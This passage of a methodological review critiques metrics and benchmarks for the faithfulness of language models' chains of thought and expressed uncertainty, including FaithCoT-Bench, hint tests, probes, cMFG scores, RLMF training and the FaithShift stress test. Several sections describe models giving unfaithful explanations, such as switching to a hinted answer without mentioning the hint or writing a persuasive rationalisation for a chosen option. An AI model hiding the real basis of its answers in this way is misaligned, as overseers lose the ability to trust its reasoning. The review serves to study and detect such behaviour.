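The experts' labels may themselves depend on correctness. They were told to ignore it, but they could probably tell which answers were wrong, and a wrong answer may make its reasoning look worse. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the difference between right and wrong answers also appears with a second label in the benchmark. This doesn't help much, because both labels come from the same annotation process and agree in 95.7% of cases. Their stronger evidence comes from unfaithful CoTs that they constructed, all of which end in right answers.

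#### Two sets of counts

The benchmark paper and the released data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed also contain different numbers of cases:

| | Paper | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |

The share of unfaithful CoTs with wrong answers is 52% in the paper and 69% in the release. With the paper's counts, using wrong answers to predict unfaithfulness would give an AUROC of only 0.64. The total grew from 1,183 to 1,303, yet the number of unfaithful CoTs with right answers fell by 78, so at least that many must have been relabelled or removed. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on the high kappa. Angdembay and colleagues couldn't recover the older labels from public files, so they couldn't check whether their other results hold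 for those labels.

### Why step removal gives reversed scores

As Angdembay and colleagues suggest, a model that has solved a problem can often recover its answer when a step is missing. Suppose it works out 17 × 6 by writing that 10 × 6 is 60, that 7 × 6 is 42, and that the total is 102. If we delete the second step, the model can work it out again, so the probability of 102 barely changes and the metric rates the CoT as unfaithful. Suppose instead that a model chooses an option for some unstated reason and writes a justification. If it couldn't have reached that option by solving the problem, the justification may be all that supports the option. Deleting part of the justification then changes the option's probability a lot, and the metric rates the CoT as faithful.

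The average scores fit this account. CoTs that the experts called faithful scored 0.230 when the answer was right and 0.371 when it was wrong. Unfaithful ones scored 0.405 when it was right and 0.397 when it was wrong. Faithful CoTs with right answers scored well below the other three groups, and these are the cases where the model is most likely to have solved the problem. Angdembay and colleagues didn't directly test whether the model was recovering the missing steps, which they could have done by checking how often it got the same answer with no CoT.

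The disagreement alone doesn't show that the experts are right and the metric is wrong. If a model would have given the same answer without a step, in one sense the answer didn't depend on that step. The experts may have approved of these CoTs because sound reasoning looks faithful. But as in the koala example, the model may have done the same reasoning internally, which would make the CoT an accurate account. A low score is therefore poor evidence of unfaithfulness on problems that the model can solve without a CoT.

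Angdembay and colleagues also tried the metric on CoTs where a hint had apparently changed the model's answer. Faithful CoTs again tended to score lower than unfaithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They acknowledge that this isn't fully independent evidence, because the faithful CoTs came from problems the model had solved by itself, where their account already predicts low scores.

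### Constructed cases against human labels

FaithCoT-Bench has only a few hundred unfaithful CoTs, so researchers often construct more to train and test detectors. Angdembay and colleagues checked whether two kinds of constructed CoT resemble the ones that the experts labelled:

- **Instructed:** they gave the model the right answer to a maths problem and asked for convincing reasoning that leads to it.
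- **Hinted:** these are the hint-test cases described earlier, where a model that had got a maths problem wrong switched to the hinted right answer without mentioning the hint.

For each kind of constructed CoT, they trained a probe to tell it from CoTs where the model had solved a problem unaided. They then ran each probe on the experts' cases, where it should still work if the constructed CoTs are unfaithful in the same way. The table shows each probe's AUROC, averaged over the model's layers.

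| Training cases | Experts' labels, wrong answers | Experts' labels, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, Llama | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Hinted, Llama | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Hinted, Qwen | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 was significantly above chance (*p* = 0.034 after correction for the two planned tests). The instructed CoTs did not transfer, even though probes could recognise them in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tested. A detector can therefore do well on models that were told to rationalise and still fail on the CoTs that people find suspicious. The same could be true of a faithfulness metric.

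The hinted problems were harder than the ones the model solved unaided, so the probe might only have learned to recognise difficulty. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with a second probe given only the questions. It partly separated the constructed cases (0.646) but scored 0.413 on the experts' cases, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the transfer. The original probe could still be detecting signs that the model was struggling as it wrote.

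Oddly, the hinted CoTs, which all end in right answers, resembled the experts' unfaithful cases only when those cases had wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both groups, the written reasoning didn't produce the answer the model would have reached by itself. This is true of many hinted cases by design, but it is a guess about the other group. The result also depended on the model and the source of the problems. When the hinted cases came from logic questions instead of maths, the transfer failed for Llama and succeeded weakly for Qwen (0.553, *p* = 0.046). They describe this analysis as exploratory.

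These findings need repeating on other data because they rest on one benchmark and, for the probes, two small models. One of the groups used for training and testing probes had only 26 unfaithful CoTs. The judge was one fairly weak model with one prompt. On the biomedical questions, neither answer incorrectness nor the reversed step-removal metric did much better than chance.

### Can people predict the model?

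Researchers can also ask people to predict a model's answers, since anyone can check those predictions against what the model actually answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a *sports* car. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, and then with it.

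The explanations raised people's prediction accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. These human results are weaker than Hong and Roth's claim that explanations consistently improve accuracy. With 700 predictions in each condition, the gain is about 14 correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. The change in accuracy also varied with the type of related question, from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, so the explanations mainly made people feel that they understood the model.

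In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer commented that they took this to mean GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. In such cases, people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction.

The explanations helped language models acting as simulators far more than they helped people. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. The simulators could decline to predict an answer when they had too little information, so some of this gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the simulator made the same yes/no prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time. Simulatability scores from language models are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation helps people.

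Even a large gain in people's accuracy at predicting a model's answers wouldn't show that an explanation was faithful, since a made-up reason can happen to predict the next answer. Researchers could test for this by giving some volunteers the real reason for a preference planted in the model and others an equally convincing false one. If both groups' predictions improved by the same amount, the gain wouldn't be evidence of faithfulness.

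## Testing metrics of expressed uncertainty

To score a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", researchers have to estimate both the model's confidence and how confident the phrase sounds, and either estimate can be wrong. Such a phrase still looks easier to score than a CoT because it describes only the model's confidence.

### Calibration and faithful uncertainty

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. If a model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be correct. Faithful uncertainty compares the model's words with its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, "It's Sydney" is faithful but wrong. Changing the answer to "It might be Sydney" would mislead people less about Australia, but it would understate the model's confidence.

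Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call confident errors like the first one "honest mistakes", which a model can avoid only by knowing more. They also show that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This happens, for example, when a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time.

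Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response that makes *n* assertions as follows:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|

Here dec(*A*) is the decisiveness of assertion *A*, the probability a reader would assign to *A* being true based only on its wording. The intrinsic confidence, conf(*A*), is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict *A*. An LLM judge rates the decisiveness and looks for contradictions. For example, a model might state flatly that Barack Obama is a US politician, then say with some doubt that he was born in 1961. If the first assertion has a decisiveness and confidence of 1, and the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the response scores 0.8.

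### From single answers to a score for the model

Scoring a model by averaging over its answers rewards confident models for never hedging. If every answer has a decisiveness of 1, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 1 minus the confidence, so the score equals the confidence. A model that never hedges and has a confidence of 0.9 therefore scores 0.9, even though its wording carries no information about its confidence.

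Yona and colleagues correct for this with a metric called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness scores within each bin, then averages the ten results. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next and so on up to 0.95, so its cMFG is 0.5. Yona and colleagues tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70.

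They treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, and say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. That is true if the model picks at random between the two extremes, 0 and 1. But if it picks any level from 0 to 1 with equal probability, it scores 0.67. A model that always uses the same decisiveness *c* scores

1 − (*c*² + (1 − *c*)²) / 2

which is 0.5 for *c* = 1 but 0.75 for *c* = 0.5. A model that answered every question with "it's about fifty-fifty" would therefore beat every model in the study.

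A cMFG of up to 0.75 isn't evidence that a model's hedges track its confidence. The rise from about 0.5 to 0.70 could come from hedging more often without hedging in the right places. Yona and colleagues' plots suggest that this is largely what happened, because decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even in two of the best cases. A study that reports cMFG should also report this correlation and the score of the best constant level of decisiveness.

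### Models with a narrow range of confidence

cMFG also has trouble with models that are rarely unsure. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, six of the ten bins are empty. A common choice is to give each empty bin a score of 0.5. A perfectly faithful model then scores (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7, with no way to do better.

Two studies from 2026 use a revised metric, cMFG\*, to fix this: Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, and Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. It works in three steps:

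1. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers, so that no bin is empty.
2. Average the faithfulness scores in each bin.
3. Average the bins, weighting each one by the width of the confidence range it covers.

If bin *j* has an average faithfulness of *f*ⱼ and a width of *w*ⱼ, then

cMFG\* = Σ *w*ⱼ*f*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Suppose there are only two bins. Half of the answers have confidence between 0.95 and 1 and average faithfulness of 0.98, and the other half have confidence between 0.60 and 0.95 and average faithfulness of 0.70. The simple average is 0.84, but cMFG\* is (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.70) / 0.40, or about 0.74, because the second bin covers seven times as much of the confidence range.

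The two studies, which share two authors, give the same formula and set bin edges the same way. Liu and colleagues mostly score short answers, while Gani and colleagues score the steps of long CoTs and bin each CoT by its average confidence. Gani and colleagues also expand MFG as "mean faithfulness gap", which is confusing because a higher score means a smaller gap.

The revised metric solves the empty-bin problem but changes what a score means. The table shows three invented models whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.

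| Model | cMFG, empty bins set to 0.5 | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Always has a decisiveness of 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Perfectly faithful | 0.70 | 1.00 |

cMFG\* separates the three models better, but the baseline of 0.5 no longer holds. A model that never hedges now scores the midpoint of its own confidence range, so two such models can get very different scores. If one has a range from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.6 to 1, they score 0.5 and 0.8, although neither ever expresses doubt.

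This makes some published scores hard to interpret. Gani and colleagues estimated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence from its hidden states and found a cMFG\* of 0.884 on graduate-level science questions. The model's average decisiveness was 0.959 and its average confidence was 0.911. A model that almost never hedged could get the same score.

A single unusual answer can also change the weights a lot. If the confidences of 1,000 answers are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, each of ten bins gets a tenth of the weight. If the lowest confidence then drops to 0.1, the lowest bin stretches from 0.1 to 0.64 and gets 60% of the weight, even though nearly all of its answers are still at 0.6 or above.

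Liu and colleagues' method ranks first on both cMFG and cMFG\*, but other comparisons change between the two metrics, although the paper reports that both rank models in the same qualitative order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores below Gemini 3 Flash on cMFG (0.54 versus 0.59) but above it on cMFG\* (0.70 versus 0.66). For Qwen3-8B, a prompt designed to produce faithful hedges lowers cMFG from 0.53 to 0.51 but raises cMFG\* from 0.54 to 0.63.

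### The metacognitive-feedback training study

Liu and colleagues used cMFG\* to evaluate a training method called reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). The model writes a confidence score from 0 to 1 after each sentence. Its main reward for a sentence is 1 − (*c* − *g*)², where *c* is the score it wrote and *g* is the agreement between samples. Smaller rewards encourage correct answers and calibration, and others enforce the output format.

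The model also predicts how faithful its own confidence scores are. When an answer earns an above-average reward for faithfulness, RLMF multiplies that part of the training signal by between 1 and 2, depending on how accurate the prediction was. In a second stage, another language model rewrites the answer, replacing the scores with hedges such as "probably".

They trained four small models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, many of them obscure, and tested the models on ten datasets. The table shows average cMFG\* scores for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

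| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. Accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Llama and from 0.55 to 0.57 for Qwen. The gains extended to mathematics and science questions, which were unlike the training data.

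Liu and colleagues say that RLMF beats standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%, but that figure is for Qwen, and the improvement for Llama is 9%. They also report that models trained with standard reinforcement learning often produced garbled text after badly formed tags. This may account for part of Qwen's low score of 0.51 with that training, so the 63% may partly measure how well the model kept to the format.

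A model could score 0.83 with constant decisiveness if its confidence covered a range of about 0.7 or less. But Liu and colleagues also plotted expressed confidence against intrinsic confidence on PopQA, and found that RLMF worked about equally well at every level. That plot is better evidence than the cMFG\* score that the expressed confidence tracks something.

It is less clear what the metric tracks, because the reward and the evaluation both use agreement between samples, and the same model, Qwen3-32B, judges that agreement in both. If agreement is a poor measure of internal confidence, training would make the model better at reporting something other than its confidence, and its score would still rise. A model can also earn more reward by giving more consistent answers, without getting better at reporting its confidence.

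The study's other main results don't settle this. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, improved for both models, but Liu and colleagues calculated it from agreement between samples, not from the model's reported confidence. In a separate comparison, people preferred the rewritten hedges to those from an earlier training method about 96% of the time, but they judged diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context, not faithfulness. A stronger test would compare the reported confidence with a measure that wasn't used in training, such as one based on the model's internal activations.

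### Does agreement between samples measure internal confidence?

In their original study, Yona and colleagues labelled contradictions by hand for 100 examples, and the resulting confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's. This shows that the judge can recognise contradictory answers, but not that a model is internally certain when its answers agree.

Yona, Geva and Matias interpret "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Under that definition, agreement between samples is the right measure of faithful uncertainty, even when the model is consistently wrong. But they also describe faithful uncertainty as an honest signal of the model's internal state, which is a stronger claim. A model might repeat an answer because training taught it a stock response, while its activations still represented doubt.

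Even the definition based on repeated answers needs a fixed temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer's probability is 0.69, and at 0.2 it is 0.88. At 0, the model gives that answer every time. Its measured confidence and the faithfulness score of a reply that never hedges therefore both rise from 0.6 to 1, although the model is unchanged.

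The studies also sample differently. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for Llama but the developer's recommended settings for Qwen, so the two models' confidence scores may not be comparable. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing them at random. If a model gives one answer in a single wording 90% of the time, beam search may return that wording once, along with 19 unlikely alternatives. If those all gave a different answer, the measured confidence would be 0.05.

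*MetaFaith* also changed the scoring so that the judge counts a sample as half inconsistent if it neither supports nor contradicts an assertion. This helps with longer answers, which rarely make the same assertions in the same order. But if half of the samples confirm Obama's birthplace and the other half don't mention it, the confidence is only 0.75, so the measure partly reflects which facts the model tends to include.

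Twenty samples also give a noisy estimate of confidence. If a model's true confidence is 0.7 and its wording matches this exactly, the measured gap between the two will still be about 0.08 on average. Across the whole range of confidence, sampling noise alone would limit a perfectly faithful model to a cMFG of roughly 0.93.

Gani and colleagues compared three estimates of confidence on the same CoTs. RCC combines hidden states with token probabilities. DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours a few candidates for the next token. The third, a version of sample agreement, restarts the model before each selected step and checks whether ten new continuations are consistent with the original step. The table shows averages over five datasets.

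| Estimate | Confidence, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Confidence, QwQ-32B | cMFG\*, DeepSeek-R1-8B | cMFG\*, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.730 | 0.813 | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Sample agreement | 0.682 | 0.760 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by the first two estimates, and QwQ-32B is slightly ahead by the third. The estimates even differ on which model is more confident. Gani and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a single estimate.

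Some of the disagreement comes from how each estimate works. DeepConf has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. A raw score of 6 becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would have made it 0.60. The faithfulness score depends on the gap between two numbers, so the choice of divisor affects it. Sample agreement has a different problem in long CoTs, where a model may continue in several equally good ways. A low score may then mean that the model had other routes to the answer, not that it was uncertain about the step.

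A close match with the model's words is a poor reason to choose a confidence estimate, because if the model's hedges are unfaithful, an accurate measure of its confidence should align poorly with them. *MetaFaith* left other measures of confidence out of its main study because they aligned poorly with decisiveness in preliminary experiments. Gani and colleagues found that the best match depends on the setting. In their CoTs, DeepConf had the highest rank correlation with decisiveness (0.631), while sample agreement had only 0.104. They suggest that DeepConf does well because it follows the local wording of the text, which is not a good reason to use it as a measure of internal confidence.

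It would be better to choose between estimates by testing them against a planted ground truth. Researchers could train a model to answer made-up questions one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, then see which estimates recover the 0.7. This would test whether the estimates measure the model's tendency to repeat an answer, but not whether that tendency matches any further internal sense of doubt.

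### Do ratings of decisiveness match human ratings?

Decisiveness is easier to check because it is defined by how people read the text. Yona and colleagues added hedges to 100 answers and compared the judge's average score for each hedge with a survey of the probabilities people associate with it. The scores generally matched the survey.

*MetaFaith* later repeated the test with 300 answers and got a less favorable result, a correlation of only 0.210 between the original method's scores and the survey. The original check may have looked better because it averaged the scores for each hedge, which hides errors on individual answers. *MetaFaith*'s own combination of judge and prompt reached 0.665, but this may be slightly too high because it was the best of many combinations compared on the same tests.

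Gani and colleagues used a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a correlation of 0.884 on short answers and 0.629 on 759 longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness. A high correlation isn't enough, because a judge that rated every text 0.2 too high would correlate perfectly and still distort every faithfulness score. The typical error was about 0.14 on short answers and 0.19 on long texts, which is larger than many of the differences between models.

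A cheaper judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a correlation of only 0.436 on the short answers when it rated them one at a time, but 0.827 when it rated them in batches of 20. In the RLMF study, Flash-Lite both rewrote the answers with hedges and rated how decisive they sounded. Liu and colleagues used a different prompt and say that repeating the earlier human checks confirmed its ratings. Even so, a different judge model would rule out the possibility that Flash-Lite was just applying the same meaning of "likely" when it rated the answers as when it rewrote them.

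The human ratings used for short answers also have a weakness, because the people surveyed rated hedges on their own, not in the sentences where researchers later put them. One example in Gani and colleagues' prompt for the judge states that there is little chance that anyone other than a certain Peruvian novelist directed a film. It gives this sentence a decisiveness of 0.129, close to the survey's figure for "little chance", but a reader would take the sentence as a confident claim that the novelist directed the film. If the test answers include sentences like this, a judge that rates them correctly will get a lower score.

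Models might also use hedges consistently but with different meanings from ours. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was 0.9 would get a poor score on a human scale, though someone who knew how it used the word could interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average confidence, again from agreement between samples, in the sentences where it used that hedge. They then used these averages to predict its confidence in new sentences.

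The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average within a dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. Most models seemed to rank their hedges similarly on different datasets, largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Excluding that option lowered the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models can apparently distinguish between hedging and not hedging, but they don't reliably use some hedges to express more confidence than others. The human scale is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for their poor faithfulness scores.

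### When both measurements share a bias

Errors in the two inputs distort the results most when they go in the same direction. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in tests of whether uncertainty scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. These tests usually report AUROC, and they need a correctness function, which decides automatically whether each answer is right.

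Many of these functions compare the answer's words with those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "1961" and the model writes "He was born in August 1961 in Honolulu". The answer is correct, but only one of its eight words matches. ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of overlap, gives it 0.22, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the answer counts as wrong.

Some uncertainty scores also penalise length. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.9 and an eight-token answer gets 0.43. The longer answer looks more uncertain, and the correctness function mistakenly marks it as wrong, so the evaluation rewards the uncertainty score for detecting an error that doesn't exist.

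The effect can be large. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and half of the answers of each length are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so an uncertainty score based only on length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the correctness function marks every long answer as wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues prove that if a correctness function's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5 and don't systematically favour any method. Errors that correlate with the uncertainty score can change the ranking of methods, and collecting more data won't correct this.

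They then compared eight uncertainty methods using seven correctness functions, four models and four datasets. The choice of correctness function changed which methods ranked highest. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive under functions based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when language models judged correctness.

Four people labeled each of 450 answers to test which functions could be trusted. The language-model judges agreed best with the human labels. Several other functions agreed poorly, partly because they gave nearly every answer the same label at the usual cut-offs. On answers where all the annotators agreed, ROUGE-L F1 clearly favored short answers, while AlignScore, a specially trained judge, separated right answers from wrong ones regardless of length.

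Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges for this reason, but warn that a judge may share other biases with an uncertainty score, such as a preference for a certain writing style. Metrics of faithful uncertainty could have the same problem. Yona and colleagues' original study and *MetaFaith* each used a single judge model both to rate decisiveness and to compare the samples. If that judge rates long, detailed answers as more decisive and is less likely to notice when they contradict each other, both inputs to the metric will rise together and the model will look more faithful than it is. Researchers could check for this by using a different judge for each input and comparing the results on answers of similar length.

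## Stress tests: changes that should and should not move the score

Researchers can stress-test any faithfulness metric by changing a case and checking whether the score responds as it should. They need to know whether the change affects faithfulness, but they often don't need to know how faithful the original case was. For example, they can test whether a judge rates long answers as more decisive by lengthening an answer without changing its meaning and seeing whether the score moves. This test doesn't require knowing the model's true confidence.

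### Invariance and sensitivity

Mohammad and colleagues set two requirements for a detector that labels CoTs as faithful or unfaithful. Its verdict should stay the same after a change that preserves faithfulness, such as rewording (invariance), and should change in the right direction after a change that alters faithfulness, such as adding a decisive hint that the CoT doesn't mention (sensitivity). MetaQuantus applies a similar pair of requirements to attributions.

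A detector needs both. One that calls every CoT faithful never changes its verdict, so it is perfectly invariant and useless. Mohammad and colleagues therefore combine the two in a single score:

score = *k* × 2(1 − *f*)*s* / ((1 − *f*) + *s*)

Here *f* is the flip rate, the share of preserving changes that flip the verdict. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of altering changes that move the verdict correctly, and *k* is the share of CoTs on which the detector gives a verdict. The constant detector has *s* = 0 and scores 0. A detector that picks each verdict at random with equal odds flips on half of the preserving changes and gets both verdicts right in a quarter of the altered pairs, so it scores 0.33.

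A detector can meet both requirements and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose researchers create every unfaithful case by adding the tag "answer: B" to the prompt. A detector that only looks for the tag will ignore rewording and respond to every change that alters faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava's edited models allow a harder test, because when the edited facts are in the weights, moving an explanation from one copy of the model to the other reverses its faithfulness label without changing any text.

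High accuracy doesn't guarantee invariance either. A detector could give every faithful CoT 0.51 and every unfaithful one 0.49. Its AUROC would be 1, and with a cut-off of 0.5 all its verdicts would be right. But if rewording moved each score up or down by 0.02 at random, about half of the verdicts would flip.

Mohammad and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *m* be the distance between a CoT's score and the cut-off, Δ the change in an irrelevant feature such as length, and γ how far the score moves per unit of that feature. If Δ is equally likely to be positive or negative and is unrelated to *m*, then for small changes

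flip rate ≥ ½ P(|*m*| ≤ γ|Δ|)

The proof works because a verdict flips when the score moves further than *m* towards the cut-off, and half of the moves go in that direction. The paper's extension to several features is wrong because it ignores that the features' effects can cancel. If rewording makes a CoT longer and less formal, and these two changes move the score equally far in opposite directions, no verdict flips, although the formula implies that some must. The formula gives the largest possible flip rate, not the smallest.

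### Which changes preserve faithfulness?

Whether rewording should move the score depends on what is reworded. Rewording a CoT after the model has finished doesn't affect the original computation, and a careful paraphrase describes that computation equally well, so the score should stay the same. If the question is reworded and the model is run again, it may reach its answer by a different route. For example, it might answer "Is a koala a bear?" by recalling memorised trivia, but answer "Do koalas belong to the bear family?" by reasoning from the fact that koalas are marsupials. If it writes the same sentence about marsupials both times, only the second explanation is faithful, and a good detector should change its verdict.

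FaithShift, a stress test by Mohammad and colleagues, includes seven kinds of change that they treat as mostly preserving: rewording, reordering independent steps, reformatting a hint, translating between English and Turkish, changing how much the model can write, switching to another model, and switching subject. They determine the effect of the writing limit from the data. Switching models is hard to justify as a preserving change because the new CoT comes from a different computation.

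The researchers had people check that each change kept the faithfulness label, but they acknowledge that the mechanism can change while the label stays the same. To look for such cases, they took 600 pairs, replaced the CoT with scrambled text of the same length, and ran the model again. If the answer changed, they counted the mechanism as preserved. This happened in 92% of pairs on average and in 86% when the model had changed. But this check is a corruption test, so it relies on the kind of metric the study is meant to evaluate. It also shows only that the answer needs a readable CoT, not that both runs used the CoT in the same way.

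Their data give another reason for doubt. Of six features they examined, a change in meaning correlated most strongly with flipped verdicts (0.234), while a change in length barely correlated with them (0.023). They treat meaning as an irrelevant feature that misleads detectors, but a change in meaning may also have changed how faithful the CoT was, in which case some of the flips were correct.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by changing the metric's arbitrary settings instead of the case. Replacing a CoT with dashes instead of dots can't affect how the model produced its original answer, so any change in the verdict comes from the metric. Young's comparison of hint-test classifiers also kept the CoTs the same, and the ranking of models still changed. When researchers do change the case, it helps to have planted the cause themselves. For example, after rewording a question that contains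 a hint, they can run it repeatedly with and without the hint to confirm that the hint still changes the answer.

### What FaithShift found

FaithShift also has three kinds of altering change: adding a cue, making the CoT mention a cue, and cutting the CoT short. Mohammad and colleagues started with 750 questions on mathematics, common sense and other reasoning. They ran two models under ten conditions and kept 14,996 CoTs. Because each question produced several CoTs, 750 is a better guide to the sample size than 14,996.

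They tested five existing types of detector and their own, SIFT. The table shows each detector's AUROC on familiar data and how far it dropped on new subjects, models and languages. The average drops are calculated from the study's results.

| Detector | AUROC, familiar data | Average fall | Largest fall | Flip rate | Share of flips attributed to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of cues | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.310 | 30% |
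| Responses to CoT edits | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.280 | 30% |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.250 | 30% |
| Behaviour and internal features | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.270 | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.282 | 82% |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.102 | 27% |

Mohammad and colleagues predicted that AUROC would fall by at least 0.15 on unfamiliar data, and they report that it did for every existing detector. But they used the largest fall for four of these detectors and the average fall for attention stability. The average fall was less than 0.15 for two of the detectors. The broader finding still holds, because every detector did worse on unfamiliar data, and the one with the highest AUROC on familiar data had the largest average fall.

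#### Random seeds

Retraining a detector can also change its verdict on an unchanged case. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so two runs with different seeds can disagree about the same CoT. Mohammad and colleagues trained each detector with four seeds and split its flip rate into a part due to seeds and a part due to the changes in the cases. They had predicted that the changes alone would flip at least 25% of verdicts, but no detector reached that level.

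They conclude that seeds cause over 80% of the instability, and that researchers should worry about seeds more than unfamiliar data. Their results support this for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, changes in the cases account for 70% or more of the flips. Across all six, seeds account for about 40%.

Even these shares are doubtful. Four different detectors have shares of exactly 30.0%, which would be a strange coincidence if each had been measured separately. For SIFT, the study reports that one source of randomness in training adds 0.041 to the flip rate, more than the 0.028 the study attributes to seeds in total.

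Two verdicts on a CoT can differ because the CoT was reworded or because the detectors were trained with different seeds. If a single trained detector judges both versions, the seed can't explain a difference. A better way to separate the two causes is to use two training runs throughout. For example, if the runs disagree on 20% of unchanged CoTs, and on 26% when one judges the original and the other judges a reworded version, rewording adds 6 percentage points to the disagreement rate.

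Averaging several training runs reduces seed noise. Suppose a CoT's score averages 0.55 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the cut-off is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the CoT falls below the cut-off 31% of the time with a single run, but only 16% of the time with an average of four. LLM judges don't need retraining for each study, but their verdicts can vary between samples, and averaging several verdicts also reduces that noise.

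#### The new detector

SIFT tracks how a model's activations change between layers and between steps of the CoT. Its training penalises features that reveal which kind of change was made to a CoT, and it can abstain on unusual cases. Mohammad and colleagues predicted that SIFT would beat the best existing detector by at least 0.10 on their combined score, but SIFT scored 0.72 and the existing detector scored 0.67. Averaging four runs of the existing detector raised its score to 0.71. When both judged 70% of the CoTs, SIFT scored 0.64 and the average scored 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

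Another prediction was that SIFT could judge at least 60% of CoTs while keeping its error rate below 25%, but it judged only about 50%. The CoTs it did not judge were longer, more often translated and more likely to end in a wrong answer, so its results come from an easier half of the data. The guarantee on its error rate also assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the cut-off, which is not true of unfamiliar data.

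Mohammad and colleagues deserve credit for reporting that three of their five predictions failed, but their comparison of detectors has more serious problems. By their formula, SIFT's reported flip rate of 0.10, sensitivity of 0.76 and coverage of 0.49 give a combined score of 0.40, not 0.72. Four of the existing detectors would score about 0.7 by the same formula.

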